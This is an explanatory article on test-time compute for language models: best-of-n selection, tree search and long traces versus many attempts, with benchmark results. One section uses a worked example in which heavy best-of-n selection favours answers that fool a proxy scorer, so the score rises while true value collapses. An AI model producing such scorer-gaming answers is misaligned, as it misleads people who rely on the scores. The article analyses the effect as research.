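Choosing the best of 64 attempts provides at most 4.6 bits of selection, about the same as keeping only the best 1 in 24 answers. Choosing the best of 10,000 provides at most 11.8 bits, or about 1 in 3,700. Doubling the number of attempts always adds less than one bit. Choosing among n attempts can also raise the probability of any individual answer at most n-fold. If a model produces a particular plan once in a trillion attempts, choosing among 10,000 attempts will yield that plan at most once in 100 million rounds of selection.

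### A hundred attempts are not a hundred ideas

The bit count correctly treats every attempt as an independent draw, but independent draws from the same model can be very similar. Say a model starts 90% of its attempts at a problem with algebra, 9% with geometry and 1% with a proof by contradiction. A hundred attempts will contain 2.6 of these approaches on average. If only the proof by contradiction works, 37% of such batches will contain no useful attempt.

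Brown and colleagues relied entirely on random sampling for variety, and they suggest that higher-level methods could add more. Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Mixing models can help, and Rance and colleagues used it to escape repeated wrong answers, but different models may also share errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this when allocating a budget by estimating how strongly errors correlate across different models and across repeated calls to the same verifier.

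### When the score is only a proxy

A scorer usually measures a stand-in for what people want, such as whether a rater would like an answer. Selection then favours both good answers and answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

In a made-up example, a model gives ordinary answers 98.9% of the time, excellent ones 1% of the time, and answers that fool the scorer 0.1% of the time. The scorer gives them 5, 9 and 10 points, but their true values are 5, 10 and 0.

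| Attempts | Bits of selection, at most | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The score is a good guide up to about a hundred attempts. After that, it keeps rising while the true value collapses. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which best-of-n results got worse as the number of candidates grew, including work by Gao and colleagues on over-optimising learned reward models.

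How soon the decline begins depends on how common the exploits are. If they made up one answer in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average true value with 1,000 attempts would be nearly 10. The scorer's average accuracy doesn't show how common exploits are, because a test on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably contain none.

A less aggressive rule can avoid the collapse. If the system in the example accepted the first answer that scored at least 9, the average true value would be 9.1, however many attempts it was allowed, because excellent answers are ten times as common as exploits and the rule treats a 9 and a 10 the same. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work in which best-of-n can stop improving when the model covers good answers poorly, and rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects answers one at a time, reduces the problem.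 But developers would have to choose a suitable threshold without knowing how common the exploits are.

These results are relevant to the argument in the first section that a system that searches widely optimises harder than one that imitates. If that argument is right, picking the highest-scoring of many outputs could turn a model that imitates people into a strong optimiser.

The bit count is evidence against this for a single choice among finished answers. Even 10,000 attempts provide only 11.8 bits, so the result is still something the model would have produced fairly often by itself. But the example shows that a few bits can do damage if harmful options aren't very rare.

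The argument is stronger when selection happens repeatedly. An agent that takes 100 steps and chooses the best of 64 options at each one uses 6,400 samples and can accumulate up to 458 bits of selection, compared with at most 11.2 bits if the same samples are used for a single choice among complete plans. Repeated selection needs a scorer that can judge unfinished work, but with such a scorer it can produce plans that the model would almost never write unaided. Training on selected answers can also accumulate selection, because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed.

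### Open problems and a strict checker

In a recent experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model makes repeated attempts at a problem, and a verifier that is very hard to fool checks them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement, without extra assumptions.

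In the official run, each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each attempt is a long session in which the model can run code, consult papers and delegate work, so it may contain a lot of search. Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each, because its prices weren't public yet and the team had used those of a cheaper model. To correct for this, the team didn't count a third solution, which had cost $405.

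The team also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. The table covers all the attempts, including the official run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra therefore solved five problems in total, for over $220,000 of compute. That is at least $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official run. The coverage law predicts this pattern, in which Astra solves a few problems reliably, a few sometimes and many hardly ever. The cost comparison is rough because the budgets and setups varied and some of the money was spent on solving the same problems again.

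The 172 failures are evidence about the group of problems as a whole, but not about any particular problem. If Astra had a 5% chance of success on every attempt, it would fail all 172 about once in 7,000 times. But if it had a 30% chance per attempt on a particular problem, it would still fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time.

Repeated solutions to the same problem also show how varied the attempts were. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 used three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. The twelve solutions therefore contain about seven different arguments.

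The strict checker almost eliminates false acceptances, provided that the Lean statements match the original conjectures, but it probably rejects some good mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it can formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

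Controlled runs like this one are valuable because people rarely publish failed attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, from January 2026, describes a database in which only 1% to 2% of AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Those figures and Astra's are already somewhat dated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. Astra's failures therefore show what one model could not do in a few attempts, and other methods could already solve several of those problems two months later.

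## Tree search over partial solutions

Best-of-n compares attempts only after the model has finished them all, so an attempt that goes wrong in its first line still runs to the end. In tree search, the model proposes possible next steps for unfinished attempts, a scorer rates the results, and an outside program decides which ones to continue.

The first section required that evaluating an alternative change what follows. That was the most difficult requirement, and readers of a trace can't check it. Tree search always meets it, because the program stores every alternative with its score and uses the scores to decide what to do next. How well the search works depends mostly on the scorer.

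### Two methods on one puzzle

The goal of the Countdown puzzle in the first section was to make 16 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The only solution is (3 + 5) × 2. Suppose a model proposes 3 × 5 = 15, 2 × 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 as possible first steps.

*Beam search* extends every partial solution it holds, scores the results, keeps a fixed number of the best (the beam width) and repeats. Suppose the scorer adds up the remaining numbers and gives higher scores to totals closer to 16. The three openings leave totals of 17, 13 and 10. With a beam width of two, the program drops 3 + 5, which leaves 10 but is the only opening that works. The other two openings can produce only 7, 13, 17 and 30. As Hariri and colleagues point out, no later computation can recover a solution once the program has pruned every path to it.

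*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) comes from game-playing programs and can return to a branch that looked bad at first. Each round has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the moves with the highest selection value.
2. Expansion: it adds a new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it finishes the attempt from there, or asks a scorer for an estimate.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the average of every move on the path.

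The usual selection rule is called UCT:

selection value of move a = Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average score of the rounds that used move a, n(a) is the number of those rounds, and N is the number of rounds that have passed through the current position. The program tries any untried moves first, and the constant c determines how strongly it then favours moves it has tried less often.

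In the puzzle, suppose a result of 16 scores 1, and the score falls by 0.1 for every unit away from 16, down to a minimum of 0. With c = 1, a search could go as follows, with selection values given for 3 × 5, 2 × 5 and 3 + 5, in that order.

| Round | Selection values | Opening chosen | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3 × 5 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 0.9 |
| 2 | – | 2 × 5 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 0.7 |
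| 3 | – | 3 + 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.95, 1.75, 1.45 | 3 × 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.63, 1.88, 1.58 | 2 × 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.70, 1.30, 1.67 | 3 × 5 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.31, 1.35, 1.74 | 3 + 5 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 1 |

The opening 3 × 5 leads at first, but its average falls as its other endings turn out worse. Meanwhile the bonus for 3 + 5 grows until the program tries it again. MCTS is useful when the tree is too large to list, but these three openings have only ten endings, so listing them all would have been about as quick.

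### Scoring unfinished work

If the program will finish only one attempt, the ideal score for a partial solution is the average result of continuing from it. That average depends on which model continues, since a strong model may easily finish a half-written proof that a weak one has almost no chance of completing.

Hariri and colleagues describe several ways to approximate this score:

| Scorer | What it uses | Main weakness |
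|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the model finds the text so far | A common mistake scores well |
| Value model | A trained estimate of the chance of a correct ending | Its errors steer the whole search |
| Process reward model | Trained ratings of the individual steps | Needs training data about steps |
| Rollouts | The average result of finishing the attempt several times | Slow and noisy |
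| Sound check | A rule that rejects only hopeless cases | Rarely available |

Rollouts can be very noisy. If continuing from a partial solution succeeds 10% of the time, four rollouts will all fail 66% of the time, and the branch will wrongly appear unsolvable.

A program can safely discard a branch for good only if a sound check shows that the branch can't lead to a solution. In the puzzle, the opening 5 − 3 = 2 leaves 2 and 2, which can't make more than 4, so the program can reject it. Discarding branches because their totals aren't near 16 could lose a solution.

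The scorer also affects how the program should combine results. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends rating a branch by its best result when a test decides success, as in programming, and by its average when scores vary a lot, as in mathematics. The highest of many noisy scores may just be the one with the largest error. The survey also reports that using about 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation tends to work well.

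### Tree of Thoughts and rStar-Math

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early system, which used GPT-4 to propose steps and to score them. In the Game of 24, each step was one equation. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rated each partial solution three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", by trying a few continuations or checking whether the numbers were too large or too small. The program kept the best five partial solutions at each step.

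This search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, and 45% when it kept only one partial solution at a time. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps in a single attempt without search, it solved 4.0%, and a majority vote among 100 such attempts solved 9.0%. At least one of the 100 attempts was correct on fewer than half of the puzzles. About 60% of the single attempts had failed after the first equation, so being able to choose a different first equation made a large difference.

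*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search covered about 70 partial solutions per puzzle with four model calls for each, or roughly 280 calls. Much of that work may have been unnecessary. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that discarding states that contain nothing new could remove 88.2% of the states in an average puzzle. That figure describes the puzzle itself, and a language model might not recognise which states to discard. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% accuracy with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, fewer than Tree of Thoughts uses. Its search can follow a promising branch straight down and stop at the solution, whereas Tree of Thoughts has to finish each level before starting the next.

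Reasoning models have since made the original result less impressive. In the experiments described earlier, QwQ-32B did about as well with a vote among three traces and no outside search, although the problems it was tested on may have been easier.

rStar-Math (2025) used tree search to produce training data as well as answers. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a small model wrote each step as an explanation with Python code, and the system ran the code to check the step. MCTS collected solutions from these steps. They served to train both the model and a process reward model, which then guided the next round of search. After four rounds, starting from 747,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME.

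Running the code can catch a wrong calculation, but it can't show that the calculation was the right one to do. The scores also combine the effects of better training and of search while answering. For comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 in single attempts, with no search. That model had a far stronger teacher, so the comparison is little evidence of which training method is better, but it shows that a small model could reach this level without tree search.

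### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

DeepSeek tried a similar training loop while developing R1. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags so a program could branch between them. MCTS, guided by a value model, searched for answers to training questions. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

One problem was that a sentence can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position, which usually has a few dozen legal moves. If a model has three plausible choices at each of 20 tokens, it can write about 3.5 billion different sentences, many of which mean the same thing. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, but found that this could trap the model in a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best available. For example, if the program samples four continuations and the necessary step has a 5%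 chance of appearing in each, the step will be missing from all four 81% of the time.

The other problem was the value model. It steers every step of the search, but DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning in enough detail. The two models were supposed to improve each other, as in DeepMind's Go and chess programs, but this didn't happen reliably. DeepSeek had related problems with process reward models, because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct.

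DeepSeek found that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but it failed to use search to improve both the language model and the value model over many rounds of training.

### Search outside and inside the model

Board games avoid both of DeepSeek's problems, since the legal moves are well defined and strong game engines can supply scores for training. They also let researchers test outside search and written search with the same model, as Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) do in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*.

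The 2.7-billion-parameter model learned only from game records written as text. Given a board, it lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each. The estimates in its training data came from game engines, such as Stockfish for chess. The model can also write out the board after a move, so in chess the search program doesn't need to know the rules.

The outside search used MCTS, with the model proposing moves, updating the board and scoring positions. The table shows playing strength as Elo ratings, where higher is stronger. Ratings from different games aren't comparable.

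| Search rounds per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | – | – |

Beyond 100 rounds, each doubling of the search added about 50 rating points in chess. The gains from the first 100 rounds in Connect Four and Hex are probably somewhat overstated, because the ratings without search rely on a cruder way of reading the model's estimates. The chess ratings are also approximate, because they use a scale for fast games, which the model with search would be too slow to play.

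For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the same model further on game trees written as text, extending the method Gandhi and colleagues used for Countdown. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model then writes the tree, passes the values back to the first moves and chooses one, in a single response. In one position, it initially ranked a losing or drawing move first, then found the only winning move after following its top three candidates one step further.

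The model's chess rating rose as the written trees grew, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. As in the maze experiments, the improvement alone doesn't prove that the content of the written search caused it.

The results don't show which kind of search is better. Schultz and colleagues tested internal search only in chess, and stopped those games once one side was clearly winning because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to build good value functions for general conversation, which is the problem DeepSeek ran into.

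### Where explicit search is still useful

Formal proof has some of the same advantages as chess. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step and reports what remains to be proved. A search program can safely abandon a rejected step, because no continuation can repair it, and can return exactly to any earlier point. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with tree search over Lean steps.

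Lean guarantees that a finished proof is valid, but the program still needs a good scorer to estimate which legal steps can lead to one. For example, to prove that a number is at least 0, it is enough to prove that it is at least 1. Lean will accept that step even if the number is 0 and the new goal is false.

Other systems avoid scoring unfinished work by making every node of the tree a complete solution, so each branch is a revision. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of working programs and their scores. It prompts a language model to revise some of the better ones, then runs each new program and adds it to the collection. This approach, called evolutionary search, suits problems where a program can measure how good a solution is, such as finding a faster algorithm.

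Sakana AI's AB-MCTS (2025) also works with complete answers. At each step it either goes wider, by generating a new answer, or deeper, by having the model improve an existing one. To choose, it estimates a range of likely scores for each option, draws a random value from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. If revisions keep failing, their estimated scores fall, and new answers become more likely. The amount of branching therefore adapts to the problem, unlike in ordinary MCTS with a fixed number of branches.

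Two newer studies tested the effect of changing the scorer. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to write reports about tabular data. The table gives the overall quality scores.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten rollouts, guided by scores | 77.9 |
| Five rollouts, guided by scores | 70.4 |
| Random selection instead of guidance | 67.3 |
| One rollout, no search | 64.5 |

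Guidance accounts for most of the gain, since random selection was only 2.8 points better than a single rollout. The paper describes diminishing returns from extra rollouts, but each extra rollout added about 1.5 points, both from one to five and from five to ten. The single rollout also used much less compute, so the experiment can't show that tree search beats writing ten separate reports and choosing the best.

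Search can hurt performance when the scorer is bad. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Reasoning Path Refinement for Small Language Models* (2026) tested ways of choosing database queries. Both methods that relied on a process reward model did worse than the same language model with no extra computation, apparently because the reward model couldn't distinguish right queries from wrong ones.

### When outside search is worth using

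Tree search depends most on a reliable way to score partial solutions that takes little compute. Wei and colleagues report typical gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming over a single greedy attempt, which always takes the most probable token, but the search used more compute than the greedy attempt. They found little improvement on open-ended tasks without a clear test of correctness. If scoring uses most of the available compute, the program can't search very far, and ranking a few finished answers may work better. A model can score its own partial solutions with little compute, but Kambhampati and colleagues warn that language models are unreliable verifiers of their own output.

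The program must also be able to return to an earlier state. This is easy when the state is text, a board position or a proof, and the branches can share the computation for their common beginning. It is much harder when an agent acts in the world, because restoring the text of its earlier reasoning doesn't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. The program can explore such branches only in a simulation.

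Finally, the task has to divide into steps that are meaningful on their own. A scorer can use an equation in the Game of 24 to determine exactly what remains to be done, but it usually can't do this with the first paragraph of an essay or the first idea for a proof in ordinary language.

When these conditions don't hold, a long trace has the advantage that the model can decide what counts as a step and when to give up. It can also learn from its failures, because the abandoned attempts remain in the text. In a basic tree search, each branch starts from a clean copy of the earlier text. That protects it from mistakes in other branches, but the model may repeat them.

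## One long trace or many attempts at equal cost

Suppose a solution needs ten successive steps, and a model has a one-half chance of getting each one right. If it can check each step as it goes, it retries the current step until it gets it right. That takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 20 step-attempts. If it can check only finished solutions, it has to get all ten steps right in the same attempt, which happens on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Each attempt contains ten steps, so the solution takes an average of 10,240 step-attempts.

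The long trace takes fewer steps because it keeps the ones it has already got right. An outside program that branches could do the same with the same check. The total also depends on how soon an error shows. If the model can check only after every second step, it has to redo pairs of steps, and the total rises to 40 steps. If it can check only after every fifth step, the total is 320.

Now make the check unreliable, so that it passes every right step but also a share *a* of the wrong ones. The model builds on any step that passes. Only at the end does a reliable test of the full solution tell it whether to start again. A step that passed the check is right with probability 1/(1 + a), so a whole trace is right with probability 1/(1 + a)¹⁰, and the average cost is

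20 · (1 + a)⁹ step-attempts.

| Wrong steps that pass the check | Chance that one trace is right | Average cost in step-attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 5% | 61% | 31 |
| 10% | 39% | 47 |
| 20% | 16% | 103 |
| 50% | 2% | 769 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10,240 |

With a check that misses one wrong step in five, the model needs about six traces on average to get a correct one, so it should combine step-by-step checking with fresh starts. Rejecting right steps does much less harm. A check that rejected half of the right steps but passed no wrong ones would only double the average number of steps the model generates, to 40.

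The example also assumes that each retry is independent of the earlier ones, but earlier sections described models that keep returning to their first idea. If the model in the example had a 5% chance at each step of never getting past a wrong idea, 40% of its traces would get stuck, and only a new attempt would help.

### When short traces can't make up for a long one

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that many short traces are a very poor substitute for a long one on some problems. Their problems use a graph (a set of points joined by links) with two separate pieces. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, a starting point and two targets. Exactly one target is in the same piece as the starting point, and the model has to say which, so a random guess is right half the time.

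One of their theorems shows that a suitable transformer can solve every such problem with a single trace whose length grows as some fixed power of the number of points. But a majority vote among traces of constant length does hardly better than guessing on large graphs, even if the number of traces also grows as a fixed power of the number of points. The proof covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and it relies on an unproven assumption from complexity theory. It shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it.

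The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from another theorem, about a simplified solver that starts at one point in a graph and can only look up the neighbours of points it has already found. The graph is a chain of *d* sections, each with a short route of length *l* and another route twice as long. At a junction, the solver can't tell which route is shorter. With slightly more than 2*ld* look-ups, it almost always succeeds. If each run is cut by a little over a quarter, to slightly fewer than 1.5*ld* look-ups, the solver does barely better than guessing, even though the shortest path has length *ld*. A majority vote then needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with *d*.

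The simplified solver's limits may not apply to real transformers. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the solver has no direct theoretical backing as a model of one, but they do have experimental support. They trained small transformers from scratch on similar graphs with dead ends added. On the largest graphs, a model trained on written-out depth-first searches always found a valid route, while one trained only on shortest routes never did. The second model seemed to choose at random at each junction and couldn't recover from a wrong turn. A random search would take the shortest route on these graphs about once in 768 tries, so by this estimate the model would need about 1,770 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

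Part of that failure comes from training, since the second model's training data contained no recoveries. But even with the search-trained model, one long trace beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Three pretrained reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, showed a similar trend. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped only beyond that point.

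### Countdown and Sudoku

In a graph, a solver can detect when it has reached a dead end. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues tested whether backtracking also helps in puzzles by training two kinds of small transformer from scratch. They trained the backtracking model on written-out depth-first searches, including the dead ends, and the direct model only on correct solutions. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model made many short attempts and was scored as correct if any of them was right.

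The researchers matched one long trace and multiple attempts by the number of arithmetic operations, because tokens late in a trace take more operations to generate than early ones. By their formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens from the 17-million-parameter Countdown model takes about 32% more operations than four traces of 1,024 tokens.

With equal compute, the direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown with four numbers but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues identify two reasons why learning to backtrack can hurt performance.

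The first is that the model copies a mediocre search. The program that produced the Countdown traces solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model made many of its mistakes in the same places. With full-length traces, the model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles. Making it larger didn't help, whereas the direct model improved with size and found most of its solutions within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies raised the backtracking model's accuracy, but not above the direct model's.

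The second reason is that the model writes out steps it could do internally. When the researchers left the last step of each search out of the training traces, the new model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, about as many as the direct model. But it failed on 19 of the 102 puzzles that the original model had solved.

Neither reason explains why the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues think the depth of the search is responsible. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while their Sudoku puzzles have 50 to 60 empty cells. In the opening example, a perfect check reduces the work by a factor of 512 for ten steps but only by a factor of four for three steps, and an inefficient search can easily cancel a fourfold reduction. To test the idea, they joined two Countdown puzzles into one, which doubled the depth without making the tree much wider. The direct model's lead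 shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank too, at least for the larger of two model sizes.

Snell and colleagues made a related point in 2024. They were the first to state clearly that the best split between improving one answer and sampling new ones depends on how difficult the question is for the model. The opening example shows one reason. If each step succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%, step-by-step checking takes 11 step-attempts and independent attempts take 29, so the choice between them matters far less.

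Reinforcement learning changed the comparison on Countdown, the only game on which the researchers tried it. The backtracking model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of the puzzles at full length, more than the program it had learned from. It had also moved away from that program's search order. The direct model's success rate on single attempts rose to about 42%, but its attempts became so alike that further ones added little, an example of the loss of variety described in an earlier section. Mirtaheri and colleagues similarly found that a model's search traces grew longer as they repeatedly trained it on those of its own routes that passed a check. Over four rounds, the share of medium-sized graphs on which it found a valid route rose from 21% to 92%.

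These models are tiny, and each was trained on a single puzzle. A pretrained reasoning model doesn't have to copy a fixed search, so the Countdown result points to a problem with training data more than with backtracking. The effect of depth seems more likely to carry over to pretrained models, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

### Splitting the budget of a frontier model

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones for six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They held the total token allowance fixed and divided it among up to ten independent runs. The table shows average success rates at each test's largest allowance, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens.

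| Test | One run | Ten runs with a tenth each | Allowance at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

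Splitting helps most on the two tests in which the model just answers a question. On the other three, the model has to run programs and build on the results, and a run with too small a share of the allowance can't make enough progress. The FrontierMath difference is too small to mean much, because the subset had only 12 problems.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting on all five tests, though with only six models, none of the five trends is statistically significant by itself. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more out of a single long run. Further runs also have less to add when the first one already solves most of the tasks.

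The comparison matches the number of tokens allowed, but not necessarily the number used. A program ended a run when the model kept submitting the same answer, and nearly all unsuccessful runs on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench ended that way. Ten runs may therefore have used tokens that a single run left unused. This is a practical advantage of fresh starts, but it doesn't show that ten short runs are better than one that uses its whole allowance.

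The HealthBench gain is probably overstated for another reason. A language model graded the answers, and its scores were often well above or below those of stronger graders. The measure takes the best of ten runs, which favours scores that are too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because high and low ones were about equally common, but that would be true only of an average. The same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

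### What a dollar buys

"Sequential" can also mean revising complete answers, which *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls solution-level scaling. Rance and colleagues say none of the work they reviewed shows that revision beats independent attempts unless the model has been specially trained to revise.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 350 tasks in four areas, using five inexpensive reasoning models. They counted every call toward the cost, including calls that judge or criticise answers. Their baseline is a single attempt, which could run to 131,072 tokens on a mathematics or programming problem, so it is already a long trace. The table shows the average change from that baseline in percentage points. The last column covers only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B.

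| Area | Two attempts, simple choice | Three attempts, model judges | Critique and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Workflows in apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

In mathematics, the simple way to choose among attempts was to take a vote. With only two attempts, a vote can't improve on the first answer unless that answer is missing. In programming, the simple method was to choose the program that passed the most public examples.

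In the last two areas, actions can't be undone, so the models drafted several plans and carried out only one. The losses there are weak evidence about the value of comparing plans, because two of the five models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, failed this way on 159 of 160 workflows. Revision did hurt performance in at least one case. DeepSeek's model completed 55 workflows when it stopped to review its work after every second step, compared with 78 when it didn't.

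The last two columns have the same spending cap, but revising usually cost much less because it stopped early if the model approved its own first answer. When DeepSeek's model spent about 10 cents per mathematics problem with either method, it solved 48 of 60 by revising and 47 with two attempts. A single attempt solved 46 at half the price. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single attempt, also for about 10 cents per problem.

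With three attempts and a judge, DeepSeek's model reached 52 at 18 cents per problem. At its off-peak rate, the same method costs 9 cents, slightly less than Opus, but is still less accurate. In programming, DeepSeek's model solved 99 of 100 problems with one attempt each, at about a cent per problem, which left almost no room for improvement. In these cases, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between longer work and more attempts.

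### When the system must give one answer

Most of the results in favour of many attempts use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. This assumes a perfect method for choosing among the attempts. A long trace ends in one answer, so its accuracy score already includes any mistakes the model made in choosing that answer.

In the ten-step example, suppose the only available check passes 1% of wrong steps and 1% of wrong complete solutions. If the model applies it to each step of one long trace, the final answer is right 91% of the time, without any further test. If the model instead makes independent attempts and submits the first complete solution that passes, that solution is right only 9% of the time. As with the imperfect verifiers in an earlier section, this happens because wrong solutions outnumber right ones, here by about a thousand to one.

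Two cases from the experiments of Yang and colleagues show the same problem in practice.

| Problems solved | Qwen3-Next, mathematics (of 60) | GLM-5, programming (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 31 | 66 |
| At least one of three attempts right | 38 | 88 |
| The model judges its three attempts | 30 | 55 |

Three attempts are clearly better than one by the measure in the middle row, but worse once the model has to choose among them. Qwen3-Next picked a wrong answer in all eight of the cases it lost. GLM-5 mostly returned no usable choice. When the researchers instead used the public examples to choose among the same programs, GLM-5's total rose to 87, and the result for parallel attempts changed from a loss of 11 problems to a gain of 21.

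The Countdown result also depends on how the final answer is chosen from the attempts. When Qin and colleagues replaced their perfect check with a majority vote, the direct model did about as well with any number of attempts as with one. Voting works poorly here because different correct solutions can split the vote, as in the Game of 24. A perfect check is realistic for Countdown, where anyone can verify a solution by doing the arithmetic, and for formal proofs, but much less so for medical advice.

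McFadyen and colleagues counted even a single run as successful if any of its submissions was right, so the model didn't have to choose among its answers. In half of the runs, the model was also told after each submission whether it was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most tests, though they report that their conclusions about splitting the budget didn't change. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the lost accuracy on some tests.

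When no checker is available to choose among several attempts, trace length can serve as a rough guide. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several traces for the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest trace was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The longest traces did worse than random ones. As an earlier section explained, long traces often started badly, so these results don't mean that cutting a trace short would improve it.

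Choosing the shortest trace also takes fairly little compute, because a program can run several traces side by side and stop them all when the first one finishes. The shortest traces were 25% to 50% shorter than random ones. If that held for a group of four, running all four until the first finished would use as much compute as two to three ordinary traces, and the answer would arrive sooner than from a single ordinary trace.
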